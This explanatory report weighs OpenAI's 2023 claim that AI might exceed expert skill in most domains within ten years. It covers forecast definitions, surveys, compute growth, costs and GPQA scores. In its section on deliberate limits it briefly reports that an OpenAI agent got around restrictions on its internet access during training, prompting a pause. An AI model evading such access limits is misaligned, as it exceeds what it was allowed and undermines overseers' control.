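# Will AI Match Experts in Most Fields Within a Decade? The Forecasts and the Evidence

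## What OpenAI claimed in 2023, and what would count as coming true

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an artificial intelligence (AI) system about as capable as people at most intellectual work. Researchers have pursued such a system since the field of AI began, and forecasts of its arrival range from a few years to hundreds of years away. Forecasters disagree about the technology, and often they are also forecasting different things.

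Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a short post called *Governance of superintelligence* on 22 May 2023 with two fellow executives, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They wrote that it was "conceivable that within the next ten years" AI would "exceed expert skill level in most domains". By then, they added, it might also "carry out as much productive activity" as one of "today's" largest companies.

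OpenAI used the forecast to argue for international oversight. Days before the post, Altman had warned a Senate committee that AI could "go quite wrong", as CBS News' *AI could be smarter than "experts" in 10 years, OpenAI CEO says* recounts. In the post, he and his colleagues defined superintelligence as future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI. They proposed that the leading developers coordinate, perhaps by agreeing to limit how fast AI capability grows each year, and that an authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect any project above a certain size. They also called for research into making superintelligence safe, which they described as an open problem.

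"Conceivable" is a weak word that someone could honestly use for an event with a 3% chance or a 60% chance. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever gave no probability, no data, and no calculation to show why they chose ten years rather than five or thirty. Their sentence can hardly turn out false, because even if AI is nowhere near expert level in most fields in May 2033, success will still have been conceivable in 2023. It is more useful to ask how likely the event is by 22 May 2033, since people can check whether it happens. About a third of the ten years had passed by October 2026.

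This report refers to the sentence as the 2023 claim. It has a skill part (AI exceeds experts in most domains) and an output part (AI does as much productive work as one of the largest corporations). Neither part is precise enough to score as written.

### The skill part

"Expert" could mean the middle of a profession, its top tenth or the best person alive, and a system might overtake the average accountant years before it overtakes the best one. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead sets the bar for AGI at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures AI with cognitive tests that people take. In one respect, this bar is harder to meet than matching experts. The systems of 2025 were far better than people at some specific tasks but still failed roughly half of these tests, many of which people find simple. A system can therefore beat experts at their specialty while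 lacking abilities that every expert has.

The meaning of "most domains" depends on whether one counts academic subjects, occupations or tasks, which will give different majorities. Whether to include physical work matters most. Electricians and surgeons are experts too, and if their work counts, robots will have to improve along with language models before the skill part of OpenAI's claim can come true. Leaving out physical work makes the claim easier to fulfil.

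OpenAI's claim doesn't mention cost. If an AI tax adviser exceeded expert skill but cost fifty times as much as a human one, almost nobody would hire it. It might still count toward the skill part of the claim, because a system can have a skill even if nobody uses it.

### The output part

The 2023 claim about productive activity is different because AI has to actually do the work. It concerns what people use AI for rather than what AI could do, so cost, regulation and employers' habits also matter.

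The word "today's" means companies as they were in 2023, so their later growth does not affect the comparison, but the claim does not specify a unit of measurement. Revenue counts everything customers pay, including the cost of goods the company bought and resold. Value added subtracts those purchases, and hours of labour ignore prices. A large retailer would rank above a large software company on some of these measures and below it on others. AI companies' revenue is the easiest figure to find, but customers may pay much more or much less for AI than the work done with it is worth.

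It is also unclear how to divide credit between people and AI. If a programmer asks for a piece of code, rejects two versions and repairs the third, some of the product is her work, and no accounting rule determines how much. The test also depends on whether to count one AI system or all of them. OpenAI's executives wrote of "AI systems" in the plural, and all the world's AI together could equal one corporation far more easily than a single system could. *Forecasting AI Progress* is a precedent for the plural reading. Its 296 respondents, all researchers, forecast when machines would *collectively* be able to perform almost all economically relevant tasks.

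The 2023 wording is about quantity ("as much"), so a large amount of routine work would satisfy it. It doesn't require AI to match a large company's ability to complete projects that no single person could. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a standard like that for superintelligence, which has to exceed what human collectives can do across a very broad range of tasks.

So either part could come true without the other. AI might equal a corporation's output by answering customer enquiries and translating manuals on an enormous scale, yet fall short of experts in nearly every field. Or AI that outdoes most experts might exist by May 2033 but be largely unused because it had arrived only a month earlier.

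### Five definitions that someone could check

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, has tried to define the event more precisely, using two definitions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. Some forecast "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast the "full automation of labour", meaning that for every *occupation* someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

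The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a standing group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, alongside superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gives the panel's definition of AGI, which specifies a percentile, a share of tasks and a cost limit. A footnote to the summary defines AGI differently, as beating the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This second definition sets a higher standard of human performance but is less strict about the range of work.

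Metaculus, a website where the public submits forecasts, runs two questions. The easier one now concerns the first "weakly general" AI system. Its older title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, implied a more capable system, but the test was of the same kind. The harder question concerns the "first general AI system". Manifold, a prediction-market site, has a copy of it, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which keeps an older version of the conditions.

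| Definition | Human standard | Work that counts | Cost limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Human workers | Every task, physical ones included | Cheaper than people | Nobody; it exists only as a survey question |
| Full automation of labour (Grace and colleagues) | Human workers | Every occupation, physical ones included | Cheaper than people | Nobody; it exists only as a survey question |
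| The panel's AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 performance | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | At most five times the cost of equivalent human labour | A majority of the panelists; the system must be commercially available |
| "Weakly general AI" (Metaculus) | Typical college-educated person | Passing as human in conversation; 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to; 75th percentile in SAT maths; exploring all 24 rooms of an Atari game after under 100 hours of play | None | A demonstration or a credible statement by the developers; a three-person vote if anyone disputes it |
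| "First general AI system" (Manifold's copy) | At least some people can do each item | Passing as human for two hours under hostile questioning; assembling a model car by robot; 90% on average, and 75% in every subject, on a broad question-and-answer test; 90% on interview-level programming problems | None | A demonstration, a credible statement by the developers or a three-person vote |

The wording of the harder Metaculus question has changed. In a March 2026 copy, Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the question-and-answer condition requires only a 90% average, without the minimum for each subject. Forecasts from before and after the change are therefore for slightly different questions.

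All five definitions are about ability. The panel's comes closest to requiring use, because the system has to be on sale, but it doesn't need many buyers. So all five could be met while the output part of OpenAI's claim remained false.

These definitions differ a good deal in how well they fit the skill part. If HLMI arrived, the skill part would have come true on almost any reading, since a machine that does *every* task better than human workers exceeds experts in most domains. The panel's AGI would also be enough if physical work does not count. Both require more than OpenAI's "most", so the skill part could come true years before either, and a forecast date for either is best read as a late date for the skill part. The Metaculus questions fit loosely because they depend on a handful of particular tests. A reasonable middle reading of OpenAI's words would be that AI does the whole job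 better than a strong professional in more than half of non-physical occupations. That reading still leaves room for argument, but far less than "conceivable" and "domains" do.

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a system drafts contracts and court filings better than nine lawyers in ten but cannot run a case, because over eighteen months it loses track of what the client wants, and it misjudges when to settle. It fails HLMI, which covers every task, including running a case. Whether it meets the panel's standard for law depends on how one divides the job into tasks. If a lawyer's work is split into twenty useful non-physical tasks and the system outperforms lawyers on eighteen, it reaches 90% and passes, even if clients pay mostly for the other two. It would fail, at 80%, if the same work were split into ten tasks and it still fell short on those two.

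The harder Metaculus question does not require a system to carry a case through, so the drafting system might well pass it. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes the more general complaint that a system could easily meet the Metaculus definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The review also finds the definition too strict, because it requires robotics. A system that outdid every kind of office worker but could not assemble a model car would satisfy the panel and fail the Metaculus question.

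### How to read a score and a forecast

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems with one another and with people. A score of 90% is hard to interpret without knowing what people score on the same tasks. An expert baseline is the result that skilled people achieve under stated conditions. Metaculus produced one in the second quarter of 2025, when 54 makers of forecasting bots entered a tournament of 348 questions about real events and a team of ten professional forecasters answered 96 of the questions. That baseline applies only to those 96 questions and to forecasters of that standard. Casual visitors to the site would presumably have scored lower.

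Predicting an election is a verifiable task, because anyone can check the prediction against the result. Devising a litigation strategy is a judgement task, which only a competent person can assess, and the assessment takes time. Benchmark builders have a reason to prefer tasks that a computer can mark, so high scores are likely to come first, and in greatest number, on tasks that are easy to check.

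The median forecast is the middle one, with half of the forecasts above it and half below. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, compares the median predictions for five benchmarks with the scores that AI systems went on to achieve. A median can hide wide disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a survey on whether AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter put it at 30%.

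The headline dates from AI Impacts are a different kind of number, though people often call them medians. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. As AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains, the analysts fit a smooth curve, F<sub>i</sub>(t), through each person's three points, showing the probability that the milestone has arrived by year t. Then they average the curves of all N respondents:

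F(t) = (F<sub>1</sub>(t) + F<sub>2</sub>(t) + … + F<sub>N</sub>(t)) / N

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%, which may differ from the date the median respondent would give. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require the analyst's judgement.

The forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, researchers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away when asked to name the year, but their answers implied 34 years when they were asked for the probability by certain fixed years. The definition makes an even larger difference. Researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but of full automation of labour only by 2116. This is odd, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. They mention that only the HLMI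 question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that only the group forecasting full automation first had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Any of these dates should be quoted with its definition.

A conditional forecast applies only if something else happens first. The panel's median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, *if* they do, a median date of 2050. Together, these imply about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), not the 50% that the date alone might suggest. The 40% is approximate because medians taken across many people do not multiply exactly. Conditions can also change a forecast substantially. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which superforecasters gave an 8% chance that AI would soon make six years'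 worth of progress in two. The estimate rose to 18% in scenarios where AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Growth in computing power can show whether one driver of progress is likely to last until 2033, but it doesn't measure skill or output. Benchmark scores are evidence about the skill part, mainly for tasks whose results can be checked, and measurements of how long a task AI can finish help show whether it can do more than fragments of a job. Trials on real professional work test skill most directly, but only in the occupations the researchers chose. Records from inside AI companies are evidence about both parts, but they cover one unusual field and often come from people with a stake in the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the evidence on automating AI research leaves out real bottlenecks,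 such as ambiguous goals and the long wait to learn whether a new method works. The main evidence about output is revenue, usage and productivity figures, which can't reflect an ability until people use it. Arguments about the limits of present methods can give reasons why skill might stay below expert level in some kinds of work, but they seldom include a date. Surveys and forecasting sites give dates and probabilities, but each uses its own definition of the event, and none of the five definitions above includes output.

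## Growth in computing power and how long it can last

Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it, called parameters, until it predicts text well. The total arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP to train GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote rudimentary text. It estimates that GPT-4, which could solve fairly sophisticated problems in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or 10,000 times as much.

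The simplest argument for the 2023 claim extrapolates from that history. Capability rose because developers used more training compute, found methods that needed less compute for a given capability (algorithmic efficiency), and let finished models calculate for longer on each question (inference compute). All three inputs are still growing. If the growth lasts and capability responds as it did before, the models of 2030 should be about as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2.

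The argument fails if the inputs stop growing, or if they keep growing but capability levels off below expert level. Power stations, chip factories and company accounts provide fairly good evidence about the inputs, but there is much less evidence about how capability will respond to them.

### What more compute buys

A language model learns by guessing the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and its loss measures how wrong the guesses are on average. Loss falls as training compute, C, rises, along a smooth curve that researchers call a scaling law:

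L(C) = L<sub>∞</sub> + k × C<sup>−α</sup>

L<sub>∞</sub> is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can always predict how a sentence continues. Researchers find the constants k and α by fitting the curve to many training runs.

Rules of thumb that Epoch AI uses give a rough value for α. Training compute, C, is about six times the number of parameters, N, multiplied by the number of training tokens. A fixed compute budget gives the best results with around 20 tokens per parameter, so C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N<sup>2</sup>, and N grows as the square root of C. The reducible loss, the part above L<sub>∞</sub>, is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of N, and therefore to the sixth root of C, so α is about 1/6. Halving the reducible loss then takes 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 times as much compute, and a 10,000-fold increase in compute cuts it to a little over a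 fifth of its original value.

This makes it fairly easy to forecast the loss of a 2030 model. Forecasting whether that model can do a lawyer's job is much harder, because nobody knows what loss a lawyer-level model would have. Most of the words in a contract are easy to guess, and the few that separate a good draft from a negligent one barely affect the average loss. Developers also train models further after this stage, for example by rewarding them for correct solutions, which can change what a model can do without much change in its loss on ordinary text. The curve is therefore a good reason to expect that a model with 100 times the compute will be better, but it can't be used to tell whether the model will be good enough to do a lawyer's job.

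### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. The difference between those bounds compounds, so seven years of 6x growth would yield 17 times as much compute as seven years of 4x growth. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) warns that data on closed models is limited after early 2025.

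Most of this growth came from spending more money. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the rise in training costs at 3.5x a year and the improvement in chip performance per dollar at 1.49x. Together these give 5.2x, close to the measured growth in compute. Developers have also lengthened training runs by about 1.4x a year, but runs of more than nine months make little economic sense. Epoch AI expects leading developers to reach that limit around 2027, give or take two years. Compute would then grow by about 3.6x a year instead of 5x, unless developers add chips even faster.

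The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5x a year, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Epoch AI finds some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, though it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

Growth has been faster at individual sites. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that serves as the usual unit). At that rate, the largest would have 6 million by January 2028, when Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million. Hyperion would fall short of the trend, though another site may be larger by then.

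Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (range 5 to 14 months), an efficiency gain of a little under 3x a year. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives a far higher estimate, but a few unusual models affect the result, according to the discussion below it. Several of the capability levels that don't include those models have estimates of 16x to 26x a year.

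These figures vary so widely partly because they measure different things. "Catch-up" progress is the fall in the compute needed to reproduce an ability that some model already has. A developer can reproduce such an ability with little compute by training a small model on a large one's answers, but this doesn't work for an ability that no model has yet. The lower figures are probably the better guide to when AI will first match experts, and the higher ones are more relevant to how quickly such a system would become cheap.

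Inference compute can partly substitute for training compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, estimates in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that a developer who uses a tenth of the training compute needs roughly 25 times the inference compute to make up for it. On longer and harder tasks, larger models gain more from each extra token, so the best performance still takes a lot of both, and the two uses compete for the same chips. Epoch AI has found that training, experiments and inference each take about a third of AI's power demand. Its *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Growth in supply offers some relief. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while raw computing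 capacity grew 2.6x.

### From GPT-4 to 2030

If training compute grows 4x a year from GPT-4's 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2023, a training run in 2030 will use about 16,000 times as much, or 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. At 5x a year, it will use 78,000 times as much, or 1.6 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used almost exactly the amount of compute that 4x annual growth from GPT-4 would give.

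In a 2024 study of whether training runs on this scale would be physically possible, Epoch AI estimated how much of each scarce input a single developer could obtain by 2030 and how large a run that amount would support. The ranges are 80% confidence intervals.

| Limit | Available to one developer by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10<sup>28</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
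| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| Time lost as chips wait for one another | Up to nine months of training | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> |

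Taking the limits together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. This is close to what 4x annual growth would require and about an eighth of what 5x growth would require.

Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit developers would meet. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a leading model of 2024, trained on 16,000 chips that drew 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would take 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, a switch to less precise arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. All the data centres in the United States used about 20 gigawatts on average in 2024.

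In Epoch AI's later work, power looks about as hard to supply as before. In 2025 it projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts of power, use 2 million chips and cost $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Developers can now build a gigawatt-scale site in about two years, which leaves time for several more rounds of building before 2030. Epoch AI also thought power would be easier to expand than chip production because the energy industry has many more suppliers.

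Chip production is roughly on track for the study's central estimate that a single training run could use 100 million H100-equivalents. That would be about 26% of the world's stock at the time, which implies a stock of nearly 400 million. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If the stock grows 2.5x a year, it will pass 400 million in 2029. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, and its customers were still asking for more.

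Data is the least certain of the limits. By the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule, a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP needs about 800 trillion tokens, while the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text in 2024. Images and video would help, though perhaps not much with reasoning. Developers can also have AI models write training data, which already works in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. It is less clear how well this works for tasks that require judgement. If developers rely on data that a machine can check, AI may become far better than experts at tasks with checkable answers and improve much more slowly at the rest of experts' work.

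### The money

The 2024 study left open whether anyone would pay for this growth, and money now looks like the tightest limit. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that such spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle combined was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or find new investors.

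For the next few years, leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world's supply.

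Sustaining growth of 4x a year would then be very expensive. If chips deliver 1.49x as much computing power per dollar each year, spending has to rise about 2.7x a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of the world's annual output. Nobody will spend that much unless AI has already begun to transform the economy.

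Larger expansions of computing power also take longer to complete. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but a large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between the decision to invest and the first results. Investors who want to see results before committing more money therefore have to wait longer at every stage. On the old trend, a developer would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer waits move that to about 2035. The size of the delay is a guess. Epoch AI allows that it could be half as large, and xAI built its first Colossus site in only 122 days. Still, it seems right that longer lead times will slow growth.

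Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* nonetheless argues that it is feasible for compute, investment, data and energy to all stay on trend until 2030. A reasonable reading of the evidence is that growth of 4x a year is likely to last until about 2028, could possibly last until 2030, and is very unlikely to last until May 2033.

### The cost of running the best systems

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, raises a different concern in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), that some of the progress in AI agents may simply reflect greater spending. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, has found that this length grew exponentially over seven years. Over the same period, the models became about 4,000 times larger and came to generate about 100,000 times as many tokens per task.

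To check, Ord defines an AI agent's hourly cost as the cost of the longest task it can complete half the time, divided by the hours a skilled person would need for that task. If a two-hour task costs $240, the agent costs $120 an hour, the same as the human software engineers in METR's data. He then reads the costs off a METR chart. At its cheapest, each agent cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, well below the engineers' rate. The agents cost much more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, and OpenAI's o3 reached $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, half of which it failed.

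Models that could complete longer tasks also cost more per hour. Ord calls this moderate evidence that practical use will fall increasingly behind what the best systems can do in tests. He cautions that the chart covers few models, that he did not plot cost against release date, and that some of the OpenAI prices are METR's estimates, which may be several times too high. A commenter in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* raises OpenAI's answer that the value of the work rises exponentially along with the cost.

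Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that these prices don't last. It points out that Ord compared only models that were the best available at release, so his data could not show how cheap an ability becomes later. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million, at about a third of the cost. The cost of a fixed level of ability falls very roughly 5x to 10x a year, the same range that *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds across several benchmarks. Epoch AI adds that this may overstate the ability of small, cheap models, which tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

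The exchange also covered reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. Ord estimated from OpenAI's published charts that it takes 10,000 times more of this training to match the gain from 100 times more inference, the computing used to run a model. If so, much future progress will require more computing each time someone uses a model, and developers will have to pay for it with every use. Epoch AI agrees that gains from this training come largely through longer outputs, but doubts the 10,000 figure because it rests on a few points from charts without numbers on one axis and because newer training methods are probably more efficient.

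Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because Ord describes what an ability costs when it first appears and Epoch AI describes what happens to the price afterwards. If prices kept falling at that rate, an agent that started at ten times a professional's wage would fall to that wage in a year to a year and a half. This delay hardly matters for the skill part of the 2023 claim, which sets no cost limit, but it could decide whether the output part comes true. An ability would have time to become cheap before May 2033 if it arrived in 2029, but not if it arrived in late 2032.

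### Turning compute into dates

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to forecast from computing power when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive, in a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. Transformative AI would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, which is a higher bar than the skill part of the 2023 claim.

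Cotra began with the human brain, which may do the equivalent of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second, and guessed that a transformative model would need about ten times that to run. She then estimated the compute needed to train it, using several biological "anchors". One was the computation in a brain from birth to adulthood, around 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP before adjustments. Another was all the computation in our ancestors' nervous systems over evolution, around 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. She gave most weight to anchors in between, which combined the size of the brain with what researchers knew about how neural networks learn. She projected how quickly algorithms would improve, chips would get cheaper and budgets would grow, and estimated the chance that someone could afford the training run in each year. It reached 50% around 2050.

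Cotra's weakest assumption concerned the "effective horizon length", which is how much experience is needed to determine whether a change to a model has made it better or worse. This might be about a second for predicting words, but months or years for running a company. The required compute is proportional to the horizon. Cotra considered horizons from one second to about 30 years, a billionfold range, and had almost no data for choosing among them.

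Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress now looks far too low. She assumed that the compute needed for training would halve every two to three years, deliberately slower than the rate researchers had measured for image recognition. Halving every two and a half years cuts the compute needed by a factor of 16 over ten years. If efficiency triples every year, the factor is 59,000. Nobody has measured efficiency for the abilities Cotra had in mind, so the larger factor may not apply to them in full.

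Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much one uses is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec had also reasoned from the brain's computing power, and expected human-level machines around 2010. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that he used Cotra's model to put rough bounds on the date, not to find the year. This is a fair defence, but bounds decades apart don't help much in judging whether AI will match experts in most fields by 2033.

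In August 2022, Cotra brought her median forward to 2040 and gave a 35% chance by 2036. She now thought that short horizons might be enough, and that AI able to automate AI research would quickly lead to the rest. In a published discussion in late 2023, she gave a median of about 13 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. That milestone is much closer to the skill part of the question, leaving out physical work. Both revisions rest more on her judgement of recent progress than on biology. The model's most lasting contribution may be its structure, which shows that a date depends on how much compute is needed as well as how quickly the supply grows.

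### Why the odds may fall after 2030

Nobody knows how much compute AI needs to match experts. If the amount is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next several factors of ten on a logarithmic scale, the chance of reaching it in a given year is proportional to how much of that range developers cover that year. When training compute grows 5x a year, they cover 0.7 of a factor of ten. If spending on each training run stopped growing and only chips improved, they would cover 0.17, and the yearly chance would fall by about three quarters.

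Better algorithms would partly make up for slower growth in compute. Efficiency gains of 3x a year add 0.48 in both cases, so the total would fall by a little under half, from 1.18 to 0.65. But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take compute, so efficiency gains would probably slow as well. However, companies could keep adding chips for years on a flat budget, as Epoch AI notes, and AI may speed up the research itself.

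*Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, just as natural text runs out. As a result, progress like that of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years. If AI still lacks the crucial abilities by about 2030, it could take decades more to gain them.

Computing power will therefore probably grow much more slowly in the last three years of the 2023 claim's decade, from 2030 to May 2033, than in the first seven. If AI is still well short of experts in most fields at the end of 2030, it will be less likely to catch up by the deadline than a straight extrapolation suggests.

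### Deliberate limits

Developers and governments can also choose to slow down. Most forecasts assume they won't. The steps in Cotra's forecast include no regulation, and the AI Impacts survey asked people forecasting HLMI to assume that science continues without major disruption. *AI in 2030*, however, lists tight regulation among the most credible reasons that growth might depart from trend.

In 2026 some developers stopped parts of their training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In late September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused all remaining tool-use training of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only once it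 was confident in additional safeguards.

So far these pauses have barely slowed the growth of compute. Anthropic also held back some of its riskier training that summer, yet Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, with spending growing 4x a year. By mid-November Epoch AI was testing a new OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. A two-week pause delays the trend by about two weeks, but a year-long pause across the industry would leave the largest training run at a fifth of its expected size, assuming 5x annual growth.

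Legal limits on training compute would be hard to design. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but it does not cap training compute. A cap would slow progress without stopping it, because developers could still improve their algorithms and spend more on inference.

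## Test scores compared with human experts

When people say that AI has reached expert level in a subject, they usually mean that a model outscored a group of specialists on a benchmark. How much this proves depends on who the specialists were, how long they had, what they could look up and how the testers marked the answers.

### GPQA Diamond and its expert baseline

In November 2023, David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search would not give away the answers. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for a testing tool, includes an example about two quantum states that last 10<sup>−9</sup> and 10<sup>−8</sup> seconds. The task is to pick which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell the states apart. A short-lived state has a blurred energy, and the blur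 is roughly a known constant divided by the lifetime, or about 7 × 10<sup>−7</sup> electronvolts for the shorter-lived state. Only one option, 10<sup>−4</sup> electronvolts, is larger than that. A physicist who remembers the rule needs a minute or two, while a biologist may not know what to search for.

The human scores come from two groups, according to Steel.dev, a site that tracks AI results. People with PhDs in the question's field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes that the researchers identified. Skilled people from other fields had more than half an hour and unrestricted use of the web but scored only 34%, when guessing would give 25%.

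Most published AI scores are for GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. Inside Job's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) describes these as questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, which reports an independent evaluator's tests, ranked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on 1 September 2026, with 95.45%. LLM Reference's *GPQA* lists a newer score of 96.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, from an Epoch AI run in October.

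AI's score of 96.4% is well above all three expert scores, though the exact size of its lead is uncertain. It leads the 65% baseline by 31 points and the adjusted 74% baseline by 22, but both baselines are for the larger set of questions. For Diamond, Inside Job gives an expert score of 69.7%, which makes the lead 27 points. The selection of questions could have raised that expert score, because if researchers keep the questions that their own experts answered correctly, those experts' average goes up.

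The ranking of the top models means very little. The first three models in Vals AI's table are less than a point apart. The test has 198 questions, so each is worth about half a point, and chance alone moves a score near 95% by about 1.5 points either way. LabIndex, another tracking site, cites an Epoch AI estimate that 5–10% of the questions are invalid. If so, even a perfect scientist could expect to score at most about 95%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

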